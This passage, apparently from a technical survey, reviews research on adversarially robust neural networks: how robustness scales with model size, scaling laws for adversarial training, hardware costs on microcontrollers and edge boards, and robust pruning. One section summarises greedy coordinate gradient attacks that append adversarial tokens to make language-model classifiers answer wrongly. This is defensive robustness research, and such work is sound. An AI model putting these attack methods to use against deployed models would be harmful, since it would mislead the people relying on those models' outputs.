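Noise in new labels is unpredictable, so no model can get its error on new data below σ². A smooth model that has fitted the noise in its training labels does well on the attacked training data. With σ² = 0.128, a perfect fit and L·r = 0.1, the gap between the two errors is at least 0.118.

More and colleagues then derived lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant from this gap. For all smooth functions, they obtained the same n^(1/d) as Wu and colleagues. When they considered only functions with small error under attack, the bound also depended on the attacker's radius. The number of parameters enters these bounds only with a further assumption about the data, such as isoperimetry, so no one has yet derived from the law how much robust test accuracy a network loses when it shrinks.

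## How robustness grows with network size in experiments

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio ran the first large experiment on network size and adversarial training in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). They took the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 and multiplied the number of filters in every convolution by a factor between 0.5 and 2. Doubling the filters doubles both the input and output channels of most layers, which roughly quadruples the weights, so the largest network had about 16 times as many weights as the smallest. At each size, they trained one network on clean images and another on batches of half clean and half adversarial images.

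Clean accuracy also rose with size, so they measured robustness as the ratio of accuracy on attacked images to accuracy on clean ones. The ratio peaked at an intermediate size with ordinary training but kept rising with adversarial training, coming close to 1 under one-step attacks when the network had twice the usual number of filters. Making the standard network two blocks deeper also raised its accuracy under a one-step attack with a budget of 8/255, from 74.5% to 75.6%.

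These ratios are weak evidence of robustness to stronger attacks, because both the training and the measurements used one-step attacks. When the attack took many small steps towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, the adversarially trained network classified only 3.0% of images correctly, hardly better than the 1.8% of a network with ordinary training. Larger networks still withstood such attacks better, with some exceptions, but none came close to a ratio of 1. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on many-step attacks, without benefit, and suggested that this might require much larger models.

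Mądry and colleagues did get robust networks from many-step attacks a year later, but found that the training worked only if the network was large enough. Their smallest MNIST network had two convolutional layers with 2 and 4 filters and a hidden layer of 64 units. They repeatedly doubled all three numbers and trained each network against PGD with a budget of 0.3, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The smallest networks learned to predict the same class for every image, although ordinary training made them accurate. As the networks grew, the loss on attacked images fell.

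Doubling the smallest network's filters and hidden units four times gives 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 hidden units, the size used for the paper's main MNIST results. That network classified 89.3% of test images correctly under the strongest PGD attack tested. About 3.2 million weights, most of the network's total, lead into its hidden layer, compared with about 12,500 in the smallest network.

For CIFAR-10, they compared a ResNet with a version ten times as wide, which did better on both clean and attacked images. The wide network's clean accuracy was 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained version classified 56.1% of images correctly under a one-step attack and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, later attacked the published network with 100 steps, and its accuracy only fell to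 45.29%. They also put its training time at 5,418 minutes, about seven times as long as ordinary training.

### Why small networks fail to train

In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) found evidence that training is at least part of the reason the smallest networks collapse. The collapse therefore does not necessarily mean that these networks lacked the capacity to be robust.

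They illustrate the difficulty with a model that has a single weight θ, a single input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(θ·x)). Without an attacker, the loss keeps falling as θ becomes more negative. An attacker with a budget of 0.6 can move the input to 0.4, which only slows the fall. With a budget of 1.2, the attacker can move the input to −0.2, which gives every negative θ a higher loss than θ = 0. Positive values are worse still, so the best choice is θ = 0, where the model ignores its input. Liu and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers in general, once the budget is large enough, no weights do better than all zeros, which give the same answer for every image.

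The example also has a kink at θ = 0. As θ passes through zero, the worst-case input jumps from −0.2 to 2.2, and the slope of the loss jumps from −0.1 to 1.1. With the smaller budget, the slope only jumps from 0.2 to 0.8. In a deep network, a tiny change in the weights can likewise change the worst-case image abruptly, so the gradient can differ sharply between nearby settings of the weights. When Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with larger budgets, the gradients were smaller at the start, and the weights stayed near their initial values for longer. At the end of training, the gradients remained large, and the weights did not settle.

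Deep networks can escape the all-zero solution, but narrow ones can also lose a whole layer to "dead" ReLU units, which output zero for every training image. Adversarial training favours dead units because an attacker cannot influence them. If every unit in a layer dies, the network's output no longer depends on the image, and no gradient reaches the earlier layers, so training cannot revive them. This is much more likely in a narrow layer. If each unit independently had a 50% chance of dying, a layer of four units would die completely one time in 16, while a layer of 64 almost never would.

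Liu and colleagues found a simple remedy, which is to start the budget at zero and raise it gradually early in training. They tested it on MNIST with the same series of network sizes as Mądry and colleagues and a final budget of 0.4. Networks with 4 and 8 filters, and with 8 and 16, failed to train when the budget was constant but reached competitive robust accuracy when it was raised gradually, so networks this small can represent a robust classifier.

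The network with 8 and 16 filters has about 200,000 weights leading into its hidden layer, which is about the size at which robust accuracy rose sharply in the experiment of Mądry and colleagues. Bubeck and Sellke compared that experiment with their law of robustness. The budgets differ, but the sharp rise may partly mark the size at which training with a constant budget starts to work. The network with 32 and 64 filters trains with either a constant or a gradually increasing budget, and the gradual increase only lowered its error under PGD from 8.6% to 6.7%.

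### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Even when training works, a larger network may be more robust, and several groups have measured by how much. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, with 36 million to 266 million parameters. They varied the loss, the number of attack steps, the length of training and other settings, and trained some networks with an extra million synthetic images. They then took the best network at each level of training compute, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations in training, and fitted a curve:

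AutoAttack accuracy = C · (training compute)^0.01

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise 58% to about 59.4%. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that more compute alone will not solve the problem.

Network size mattered more when the training set included synthetic images. Without them, the choice of loss and averaging weights during training made a larger difference. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' finding that CIFAR-10 has too little training data, a shortage that extra capacity alone does little to relieve.

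The curve may be too pessimistic, however. The best of the 320 networks reached 60.14% under AutoAttack. When Debenedetti and colleagues repeated one training recipe with a published accuracy of 63.58%, they reached only 59.92% and could not find the reason. They also used at most a million synthetic images, far fewer than later work.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They made the images with several generators and settings, so that image quality varied as well. The formula they fitted to the results can be written as

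L = A / N^a + B·(1 + FID)^u / D^b + E·(1 + FID)^v

Here L is the TRADES loss on test images, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures how much the synthetic images differ statistically from real ones and is zero for a perfect generator. The other letters are constants fitted to the data.

The first term is the loss due to limited network size, which more data cannot reduce. The second is the loss due to limited data, which is larger when the images are poor because each image then reduces the loss by less. The third is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. It also grows as image quality falls, because a network trained on slightly wrong images learns a task that differs slightly from the intended one.

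Training takes about 7,822·N·D operations, compared with the usual estimate of 6·N·D for language models. Two factors account for most of the difference. A convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image, about 145 times on average in WideResNet-70-16. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that adversarial training with ten attack steps takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training. Multiplying 6 by 145 and by 9 gives about 7,800.

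The formula then gives the network size and amount of data that minimize loss for a fixed amount of compute. In its main version, the best network size grows as compute^0.48 and the best number of images as compute^0.52. With ten times the compute, the network should be about 3.0 times as large and trained on about 3.3 times as many images.

By this standard, the CIFAR-10 record holder of the time, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training. Its AutoAttack accuracy was 70.69%. With the same training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million parameters on more images, and it reached 71.59%. They then spent more compute on a WideResNet-94-16, which has about 366 million parameters if you add up its layers. It reached 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. That is 2.1 percentage points better than the 79-million-parameter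 network, with 4.6 times as many parameters and more training compute.

### Training a smaller network for longer

The compute-optimal network needs the least compute to train for its level of robustness, but someone running a network on a small device may prefer a smaller one. Bartoldson and colleagues calculated how much more training compute a smaller network would need. Starting from the optimum, they shrank the network in the formula and increased the number of training images until the predicted loss matched that of the optimal network. A network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more training compute, because it must train on about 2.2 times as many images but each image takes half as much compute.

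A moderate departure from the best size requires little extra compute because the loss curve is flat near its minimum. The extra compute rises quickly further from the best size. The 10% figure implies that a network a quarter of the optimal size would need roughly 50% more compute. If the network is small enough, the first term of the formula alone exceeds the larger network's loss above the floor, and no amount of training can make up for the missing parameters.

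Halving a network's size also roughly halves the computation needed to classify each image, so extra training can reduce total computation when the network classifies many images. But the formula comes from WideResNets with at least 6 million parameters. MobileNetV2 has 2.3 million, and a model for a microcontroller may have far fewer. Very small networks may also have the training failures that Liu and colleagues described, which the formula doesn't account for. Longer training also requires many new images, because repeating the same 50,000 leads to robust overfitting.

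### The plateau near 90%

The third term of the formula implies a limit on robust accuracy at any network size. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024.

To find out where the limit comes from, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified after AutoAttack altered them. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the altered images, and the three people later classified the originals too. On average, the people were 25 percentage points less accurate on the altered images than on the originals. If they had classified all the remaining test images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, almost the same as the predicted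 limit.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because, once altered, they no longer clearly showed their original class. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, for example because a horse had come to look like another animal. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

Three participants from the research team are a small and unusual sample, and the close match with the formula may be partly luck. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, and attacks designed to fool people might lower human accuracy further. Still, the study gives good reason to think that part of the gap between clean and robust accuracy comes from the benchmark. An 8/255 budget is sometimes enough to change what a 32 × 32 image shows, and increasing capacity can't close that part of the gap.

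### When extra width does not help

The results of Mądry and colleagues led many researchers to use very wide networks for adversarial training. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) examined this practice in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* by splitting robust accuracy into clean accuracy and what they called perturbation stability. Perturbation stability is the share of images for which no alteration within the budget changes the network's answer, correct or not.

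In one experiment, 34-layer WideResNets of various widths were trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and the same training settings. As width increased, clean accuracy rose but stability fell steadily. The network with five times the base width had slightly higher robust accuracy than the one with ten times the base width, despite having about a quarter as many parameters (roughly 11.5 million versus 46.2 million).

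Wu, Chen and colleagues explain the loss of stability with a theory of very wide networks, in which the local Lipschitz constant grows with width if the training settings stay the same. This is consistent with the law of robustness, in which more parameters allow a smaller Lipschitz constant. The law describes the smoothest function that a network of a given size could represent, and the training procedure in the width experiment may find a less smooth one.

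The remedy is to retune β, the weight on the stability term in TRADES, for larger networks. Researchers had often tuned it on a small network and kept the same value for a large one. Wu, Chen and colleagues found that wider networks need a larger β to benefit from their extra width. An experiment that uses one β for all sizes can therefore make large networks look worse than they are.

Robustness also depends on where in the network the parameters are. A WideResNet has three stages, and each stage after the first works at half the previous resolution with twice as many channels. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that narrowing only the first or only the second stage reduced robustness, but narrowing only the last could improve it, as long as enough filters remained for the network to learn properly.

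This is useful for compression because the last stage has most of the parameters, about 35 million of the 46.2 million in WideResNet-34-10. Halving that stage's width would remove about 26 million parameters, more than half the network's total.

Huang and colleagues varied depth and width more broadly and found no substantial correlation between either one and robustness. Among networks with the same computational budget, robustness varied considerably depending on how layers and channels were divided among the three stages. The most robust networks had on average twice as many layers in each of the first two stages as in the last, with widening factors in the ratio 2 : 2.5 : 1. The standard WideResNet uses the same depth and widening factor in all three stages.

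*RobArch* (2023) extends the result to networks with four stages. Robustness improved when each stage was deeper than the one before, except for the last, which had to be much shallower. Inverted bottlenecks harmed robustness in the same experiments, especially in the later stages. These blocks, which widen their channels internally and then narrow them again, are the basic building blocks of MobileNetV2. A compact network made of them may therefore be less robust because of its block design as well as its small size.

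*Robust Principles* (2023) turns these findings into a rule for scaling a network up or down. The rule sets the average ratio of width to depth across all stages except the last, which is excluded because reducing that stage improves robustness. A WideResNet redesigned this way raised the CIFAR-10 record from 70.69% to 71.07%. Bartoldson and colleagues, who later beat that record, got a larger gain of 0.9 points from a much smaller standard WideResNet by choosing better training settings.

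### The most robust image classifiers

The top-ranked networks are still large. In Bunzel's data from July 2026, the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 75.28%, reached by a WideResNet-94-16. Bartoldson and colleagues had trained the same architecture to 73.71%. The additional 1.6 points come from MeanSparse, a technique that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. The CIFAR-10 entries in these data end in 2024. On ImageNet, the leader is a Swin-L, a transformer with about 197 million parameters, which also uses MeanSparse and reaches 62.12% with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

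Among the top-ranked networks, larger ones tend to be more robust, but the trend is loose. The 79-million-parameter network of Bartoldson and colleagues would still beat the 267-million-parameter record holder of 2023, and its robust accuracy of 71.59% is less than four percentage points below the current leader's. Rankings also make size look more important than it is, because groups with the resources to train the largest networks can usually also use more data and train for longer.

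Larger models also tend to resist some other kinds of attack better. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models with visible changes such as geometric masks, noise and unusual artistic styles. These attacks have no perturbation budget, and the attacker knows nothing about the network's weights. On average, a tenfold increase in model size lowered the attacks' success rate by 13.4 percentage points, while a tenfold increase in training data lowered it by 3.2 points. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so the extra data may explain part of the 13.4-point drop. Most of the 36 models had no adversarial training, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much capacity such training needs.

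### Language models of different sizes

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments on text in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They turned models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families into classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam or judging whether a film review is positive. The Pythia models had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Text has no pixel budget, so the main attack, greedy coordinate gradient, adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of the input and repeatedly replaces them with ones that make the model more likely to answer wrongly.

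Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. When the task was to judge which of two words is longer, size made no difference.

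Howe and colleagues ran adversarial training in rounds. In each round, they attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more compute that their total was higher. With enough rounds, the attack's success rate fell below 5% for models of all sizes, so none collapsed as the small MNIST networks did. However, these tasks are easy, and even the smallest model had already been trained on a large body of text.

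Larger models had a clearer advantage when the attack changed. Howe and colleagues trained models against attacks that added tokens at the end of the input, then tested them with the tokens inserted nine tenths of the way through. The large models kept most of their robustness, while the small ones improved more slowly with further training or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably robust.

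Howe and colleagues also found that when a defender doubled the compute for adversarial training, an attacker could keep the same success rate with less than double the attack compute. This held at every model size they tested, but the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continues, sufficiently large models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend.

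## What the extra size costs on small devices

Robust networks are harder to run on small devices because they are usually larger. An adversarially trained network takes no more computation to run than an ordinary network of the same design, because the attack steps that slow down training aren't used to classify new images. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) compares several training methods on the same ResNet-50, and the computation per prediction is identical for all of them.

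Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FedProphet*, point out that adversarial training needs large models, which devices with little memory can train only by slowly swapping data in and out. Robust networks may also tolerate hardware faults less well. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) cites experiments in which adversarial training made fully connected networks more sensitive to changes in their weights, which is a drawback on chips whose memory cells can get stuck at a wrong value.

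### Memory for weights and intermediate results

At the usual 4 bytes per parameter, the 267 million parameters of WideResNet-70-16 take up about 1.07 GB. The 79-million-parameter network that beat it takes up about 316 MB. The smallest WideResNet in Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling experiments has 6 million parameters and takes up about 24 MB.

A current phone can hold any of these. Google lists 12 GB of RAM for the Pixel 11, and NVIDIA lists 8 GB for the Jetson Orin Nano, an embedded board with a small graphics processor. Microcontrollers have thousands of times less. STMicroelectronics' *STM32H7 series* lists chips with at most 2 MB of flash, the permanent memory that holds the weights and the program. A newer chip with a neural accelerator has 4.2 MB of RAM, according to STMicroelectronics' *Achieve new performance levels in industrial and consumer applications with STM32N6*.

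| Device | Memory | 4-byte weights that would fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 11 phone | 12 GB RAM | 3 billion |
| Jetson Orin Nano board | 8 GB RAM | 2 billion |
| STM32N6 microcontroller | 4.2 MB RAM | 1.05 million |
| STM32H7 microcontroller | Up to 2 MB flash | 0.5 million |

Even MobileNetV2, at 9.2 MB, is too large for either microcontroller unless the designer adds external memory, which is slower. The program also needs space. In *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026), a 2.72 MB model overflowed an RP2040 chip's 2.09 MB of flash by 0.95 MB, so everything besides the model took about 0.33 MB. Smaller models ran, and RAM was never the limit.

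RAM holds scratch space and the activations, the outputs each layer passes to the next (*Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers*, 2025). The memory activations need depends on the number of channels and the image size. In the first stage of ResNet-18, 64 channels at 1,024 positions produce 65,536 values, which take 262 KB. A block with a shortcut has to keep its input while it computes, so it may need room for three sets of activations at once, or 786 KB. STM32H7 chips have between 564 KB and 1.4 MB of RAM. In WideResNet-70-16, one set of activations from the first stage takes 1.05 MB. Removing individual weights doesn't reduce any of these figures, because every channel still produces an output.

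### Operations, latency and energy

Chip makers usually count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so ResNet-18 needs about 1.1 billion operations per image. STMicroelectronics lists a peak speed of 1 billion operations per second for the STM32H7 and 600 billion for the STM32N6's accelerator. Even if memory were no obstacle, ResNet-18 would need at least 1.1 seconds per image on the STM32H7, and WideResNet-70-16 about 78 seconds. On the STM32N6, the minimum would be 2 milliseconds for ResNet-18 and 0.13 seconds for WideResNet-70-16.

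On faster hardware, reading the weights can take longer than multiplying them. The Jetson Orin Nano reads 102 GB per second from memory. If the weights do not fit in the processor's cache, reading 1.07 GB takes 10.5 milliseconds per image, and reading 316 MB takes 3.1 milliseconds. Processing several images together reduces the reading time per image, but a camera or sensor often delivers one at a time.

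Parameter count is a poor guide to latency. In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran two adversarially trained classifiers of radar images on the same small chip. AlexNet, with 57 MB of weights, took 2.55 milliseconds per image, while Attn-CNN, with 0.72 MB, took 17.38 milliseconds. Most of AlexNet's weights are in fully connected layers, which use each weight only once per image, while Attn-CNN's convolutions need 2.5 times as many multiply-accumulates.

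Energy per prediction is power multiplied by time, so a chip that draws little power can still use a lot of energy if it is slow. *Deep Microcompression* (2026) reports a tiny network with 131,040 multiply-accumulates running on an ATmega328P, an 8-bit microcontroller. Each prediction took 2.8 seconds and an estimated 0.308 joules, an average of 0.11 watts. In *ORBITAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026), a Jetson Orin Nano drew 14.2 watts while classifying brain signals, but each prediction took 0.17 milliseconds and 0.0024 joules. The comparison is rough because the networks are different, but the low-power chip used more than 100 times as much energy per prediction.

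### Storing a sparse network

ResNet-18 takes 44.7 MB before pruning. At 90% sparsity, the remaining 1.117 million weights take 4.5 MB, plus extra space to record their positions.

| Storage format for ResNet-18 | Size | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, including zeros | 44.7 MB | None |
| Kept weights, each with a 32-bit position | 8.9 MB | 5.0 times |
| Kept weights, each with a 16-bit position | 6.7 MB | 6.7 times |
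| Kept weights, plus one bit per original weight | 5.9 MB | 7.6 times |

Sixteen bits are enough to store a weight's position if it is counted from the start of each filter, since the largest filters have 512 × 9 = 4,608 weights. The one-bit format stores the mask. If the mask has no regular pattern, even the best possible code needs about 0.47 bits per original weight, which would make the total 5.1 MB, a saving of 8.7 times.

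The mask takes up a larger share of the compressed network when each weight uses fewer bits. With 8-bit weights, the full network takes 11.2 MB and the kept weights 1.1 MB, but the mask still takes 1.4 MB, so the compression ratio falls to 4.4. The device also needs software that can compute directly with the compressed weights, because unpacking them into ordinary arrays would put the zeros back in memory.

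### Why removing weights may not save time

Processors get much of their speed from multiplying blocks of neighbouring weights at once, and a zero in a block takes as much time as any other weight. If a block holds 16 weights and pruning has removed 90% of all weights at random, only 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, of the blocks consist entirely of zeros. Skipping these blocks saves at most 19% of the multiplication time, although 90% of the multiplications are unnecessary.

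Software can instead work through a list of the kept weights, but it then has to look up each weight's position and fetch the matching activation from a different place in memory. If this made each kept weight take five times as long to process, doing a tenth as many multiplications would only double the speed.

Structured pruning avoids the problem by removing whole channels, which leaves a smaller dense network that needs no list of positions and runs with ordinary software. A convolution's weight count is proportional to its input channels times its output channels, so removing about 68% of the channels in every layer removes about 90% of the weights. For example, cutting a layer with 3 × 3 filters from 64 input and output channels to 20 of each reduces its weights from 36,864 to 3,600. On a 32 × 32 image, its multiply-accumulates fall from 37.7 million to 3.7 million, and its output shrinks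 from 262 KB to 82 KB.

Structured pruning therefore reduces all the demands on the device, but it also narrows the layers, and the bounds of Kim and colleagues suggest that robust networks may need wide layers. Of the 26 robust pruning methods that Piras and colleagues catalogued, 13 remove only single weights, five remove only whole structures, and eight can do either.

Some chips support a compromise. NVIDIA's Ampere processors, including the one in the Jetson Orin Nano, can skip zeros if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The chip stores two weights from each group, with two bits for the position of each, and does half the multiplications. NVIDIA advertises a peak speed of 67 trillion operations per second for the board, which Waveshare's *N-VIDIA Jetson Orin Nano Super AI Development Kit* lists as the speed for sparse networks, with 33 trillion for dense ones.

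A network with 90% sparsity gains no more from this feature than one with 50%, because the chip still processes two weights per group of four even if both are zero. The 90% network may also need changes before it can use the feature. If its kept weights are scattered at random, about 0.4% of the groups have three or four of them, which is over the limit of two. In ResNet-18, pruning would have to remove more weights from about 10,000 groups.

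### Robust networks on real hardware

Wickramasinghe and colleagues measured robust accuracy, latency and energy for the same networks on several kinds of hardware. They trained each network with PGD and a budget of 8/255, removed channels, and fine-tuned it with the same adversarial training. For each channel, their method estimates how much removing it would save on the target hardware and divides this by a score for the channel's importance to robustness. It removes the channel with the highest ratio first.

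They also used quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits, here 8 instead of 32. The table shows their results for AlexNet on MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten types of vehicle. Robust accuracy is measured against a 20-step PGD attack, and latency and energy are per image.

| AlexNet version | Robust accuracy | Size | Server CPU | GPU | Large FPGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 32-bit | 75.42% | 228 MB | 10.90 ms, 682 mJ | 1.08 ms, 170 mJ | Not measured |
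| Pruned, 32-bit | 73.94% | 50 MB | 4.52 ms, 283 mJ | 0.98 ms, 154 mJ | Not measured |
| Full, 8-bit | 74.72% | 57 MB | 1.36 ms, 85 mJ | 0.41 ms, 29 mJ | 0.98 ms, 25 mJ |
| Pruned, 8-bit | 73.11% | 12.5 MB | 1.27 ms, 79 mJ | 0.40 ms, 32 mJ | 0.22 ms, 6 mJ |

Pruning removed 67% of the multiply-accumulates, but the 32-bit network ran only 9% faster on the GPU. GPU software works best with certain channel counts, and pruning can leave a layer with a less efficient count. Wickramasinghe and colleagues also used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be configured for a particular task. They fitted the circuits to the pruned layers, and latency fell by 78%. Quantization helped more than pruning on the CPU and GPU, and it reduced robust accuracy less.

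These are server-class machines, but the researchers also tested a smaller FPGA, the ZCU104, which is comparable to chips used in satellites. Pruning the 8-bit AlexNet for speed cut its time per image from 2.55 to 0.49 milliseconds and lowered its robust accuracy from 74.72% to 71.59%. Attn-CNN's time fell from 17.38 to 3.33 milliseconds, and its robust accuracy fell from 75.71% to 70.76%. At a slower clock speed, AlexNet took 0.94 milliseconds and used 2.8 millijoules per image. The robustness figures come from PGD alone, so AutoAttack would probably lower them.

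Rehman and Shafique measured much smaller savings on the Jetson Orin Nano. Their network, EEGNet, uses the brain's electrical signals to recognise which of four movements a person is imagining. Removing half its channels cut the parameters by 52% and the multiply-accumulates by 50%, but latency fell only from 0.171 to 0.158 milliseconds and energy from 2.43 to 2.04 millijoules. Fixed overheads probably take up most of the time in a network this small.

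With TRADES training, robust accuracy under four attacks fell from 24.7% for the full network to 19.7% for the half-width one. The attack budget was 0.005, on a different scale from the image budgets. If the four classes are equally common, a network that always predicts the same class would score 25%, so these experiments are better evidence about the hardware than about robustness.

Quantization does not always save time either. On the same board, the 8-bit versions of EEGNet used about twice as much time and energy as the 16-bit ones, because the board spent extra time converting between number formats. The survey *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026) reports that quantization cut the latency of larger image classifiers by 55% and 67% on Jetson boards. Quantization also does not replace robust training. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical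 Transformers* (Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem, 2026) tested an 8-bit network on malaria images. The network lost only 0.11% of its clean accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 0% under PGD.

For microcontrollers, Alanazi and Alshammari (2026), in *Lightweight Security-by-Design for TinyML Models in Constrained Embedded Environments*, made robustness a criterion in the search for a small network. They scored each compressed candidate by

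0.5 · clean accuracy − 0.35 · (1 − robust accuracy) + 0.15 · share of storage saved

Losing ten points of robust accuracy therefore lowers a candidate's score by 0.035, which it could offset only by saving another 23% of the original storage. The chosen network detects attacks on industrial sensors from 61 measurements, a far smaller input than a CIFAR-10 image. The complete system used at most 62 KB of RAM, took less than 10 milliseconds per prediction and reached a clean accuracy of 94.3%. Adversarial attacks on the system succeeded 38.9% of the time, compared with 60% to 84% for the other models tested. However, the system includes a monitor that strengthens its defences when incoming data look unusual, so the compressed network accounts for only part of this improvement.

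## Pruning a network after robust training

Most robust pruning methods follow the classical routine of training, pruning and fine-tuning, with adversarial training in the first and last steps. Of the 26 methods that Piras and colleagues surveyed, 15 work this way. Because pruning starts from a trained network, the first step can use whichever form of adversarial training works best at the time.

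Fine-tuning matters most when the pruning is crude. In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) pruned adversarially trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and tested them without fine-tuning. Accuracy almost always fell to 10%, the same as guessing. They also found that adversarial training leaves fewer weights near zero than ordinary training does, so magnitude pruning can remove fewer weights without much loss of accuracy. Some methods prune a few weights at a time and fine-tune after each round, but the comparisons cited in the survey found little benefit over pruning once.

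### The robust mask problem

The second step can be written as a search for the mask with the lowest loss under attack:

min over m of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L( θ ⊙ m, x + δ, y ) ], with at most k ones in m

The weights θ keep their values from the first step. The inner maximum is the only addition to the ordinary pruning problem, but evaluating each mask takes much more computation because of it. An alteration that makes the dense network misclassify an image may not work on the pruned one, so every candidate mask needs a new attack on the training images.

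Pruning a robust network also faces the obstacles of ordinary pruning. There are far too many masks to try, and gradient descent can't search them directly. Judging the weights one at a time is unreliable because their effects interact. If two weights are redundant with each other, removing either one does no harm, but removing both may ruin the network. Each method below replaces the search over masks with a problem that gradient descent can handle.

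### ADMM: training and projection in turn

Ye and colleagues used the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a general technique for optimisation under constraints. It keeps two copies of the weights. Training can change the first copy, θ, freely, while the second, z, must always have the required sparsity. A third set of numbers, u, accumulates the difference between them. Each round has three updates:

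θ ← the minimiser of E [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ] + (ρ/2) · ‖θ − z + u‖²

z ← Π( θ + u )

u ← u + θ − z

The first update is adversarial training with a penalty of strength ρ that pulls θ towards z − u. In practice, this update uses a limited amount of training instead of finding the exact minimum. The second update is the projection Π onto the allowed sparsity. For single weights, it keeps the k largest entries by absolute value and sets the others to zero. For filters, it keeps those with the largest overall size.

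Suppose a layer has the weights 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and only two can be kept. With u at zero, the projection gives z = (0.9, 0.5, 0), and u becomes (0, 0, 0.4). The penalty then pulls the weights towards (0.9, 0.5, −0.4). If the third weight is unnecessary, training shrinks it to about zero and the projection drops it again. But if shrinking it raises the loss under attack, training may lower it only to 0.2. Then θ + u is (0.9, 0.5, 0.6), so the projection keeps the third weight and drops the second. ADMM can therefore reverse an early decision, which a single round of magnitude pruning can't do.

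ADMM had only a small advantage over plain pruning with fine-tuning unless the network shrank a lot. When Ye and colleagues halved the width of a narrow ResNet, robust accuracy was 37.90% with ADMM and 38.05% without it. When they cut a full-width ResNet-18 to a sixteenth of its width, robust accuracy was 37.99% with ADMM and 36.18% without it.

### Pruning a large network or training a small one

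Earlier research had found that, for ordinary networks, training a small network from scratch could work as well as pruning a large one to the same shape. Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with adversarial training. They removed whole filters, so the pruned network had the same layers as the one trained from scratch. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under PGD, with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. For each size, it shows the best result from any larger starting network.

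| Final network | Trained from scratch | Pruned from a larger network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 and 4 filters | 11.35% / 11.35% | 97.31% / 92.16% |
| MNIST, 4 and 8 filters | 11.35% / 11.35% | 98.31% / 93.93% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 at 1/16 width | 57.16% / 34.40% | 64.52% / 38.01% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 at 1/8 width | 71.16% / 42.45% | 73.36% / 43.17% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 at 1/4 width | 77.35% / 44.99% | 78.85% / 47.19% |
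| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 at 1/2 width | 77.26% / 47.28% | 81.83% / 48.00% |

The dramatic MNIST results mostly reflect training failures, which Liu and colleagues overcame for the network with 4 and 8 filters by raising the budget gradually. The pruned versions show that even the smallest network can be robust. Ye and colleagues tried seven ways of setting the initial weights and three optimisers on the smallest network, and the best combination averaged 70.47% robust accuracy. They did not vary the budget during training, so their baseline is weaker than it could have been.

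The ResNets are a fairer test because they trained successfully at every size. Here pruning improved robust accuracy by 0.7 to 3.6 points and clean accuracy by 1.5 to 7.4. Too little training is unlikely to explain this, since the small networks trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training set), and for longer if the loss was still falling. Ye and colleagues used the loss on the test set to decide when to stop, which is a weakness, though they did this for both kinds of network.

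Pruning a larger network does not always give a better result. The smallest MNIST network reached 92.16% when pruned from a network eight times as wide, but only 87.79% when pruned from one sixteen times as wide.

### HYDRA: a score for every weight

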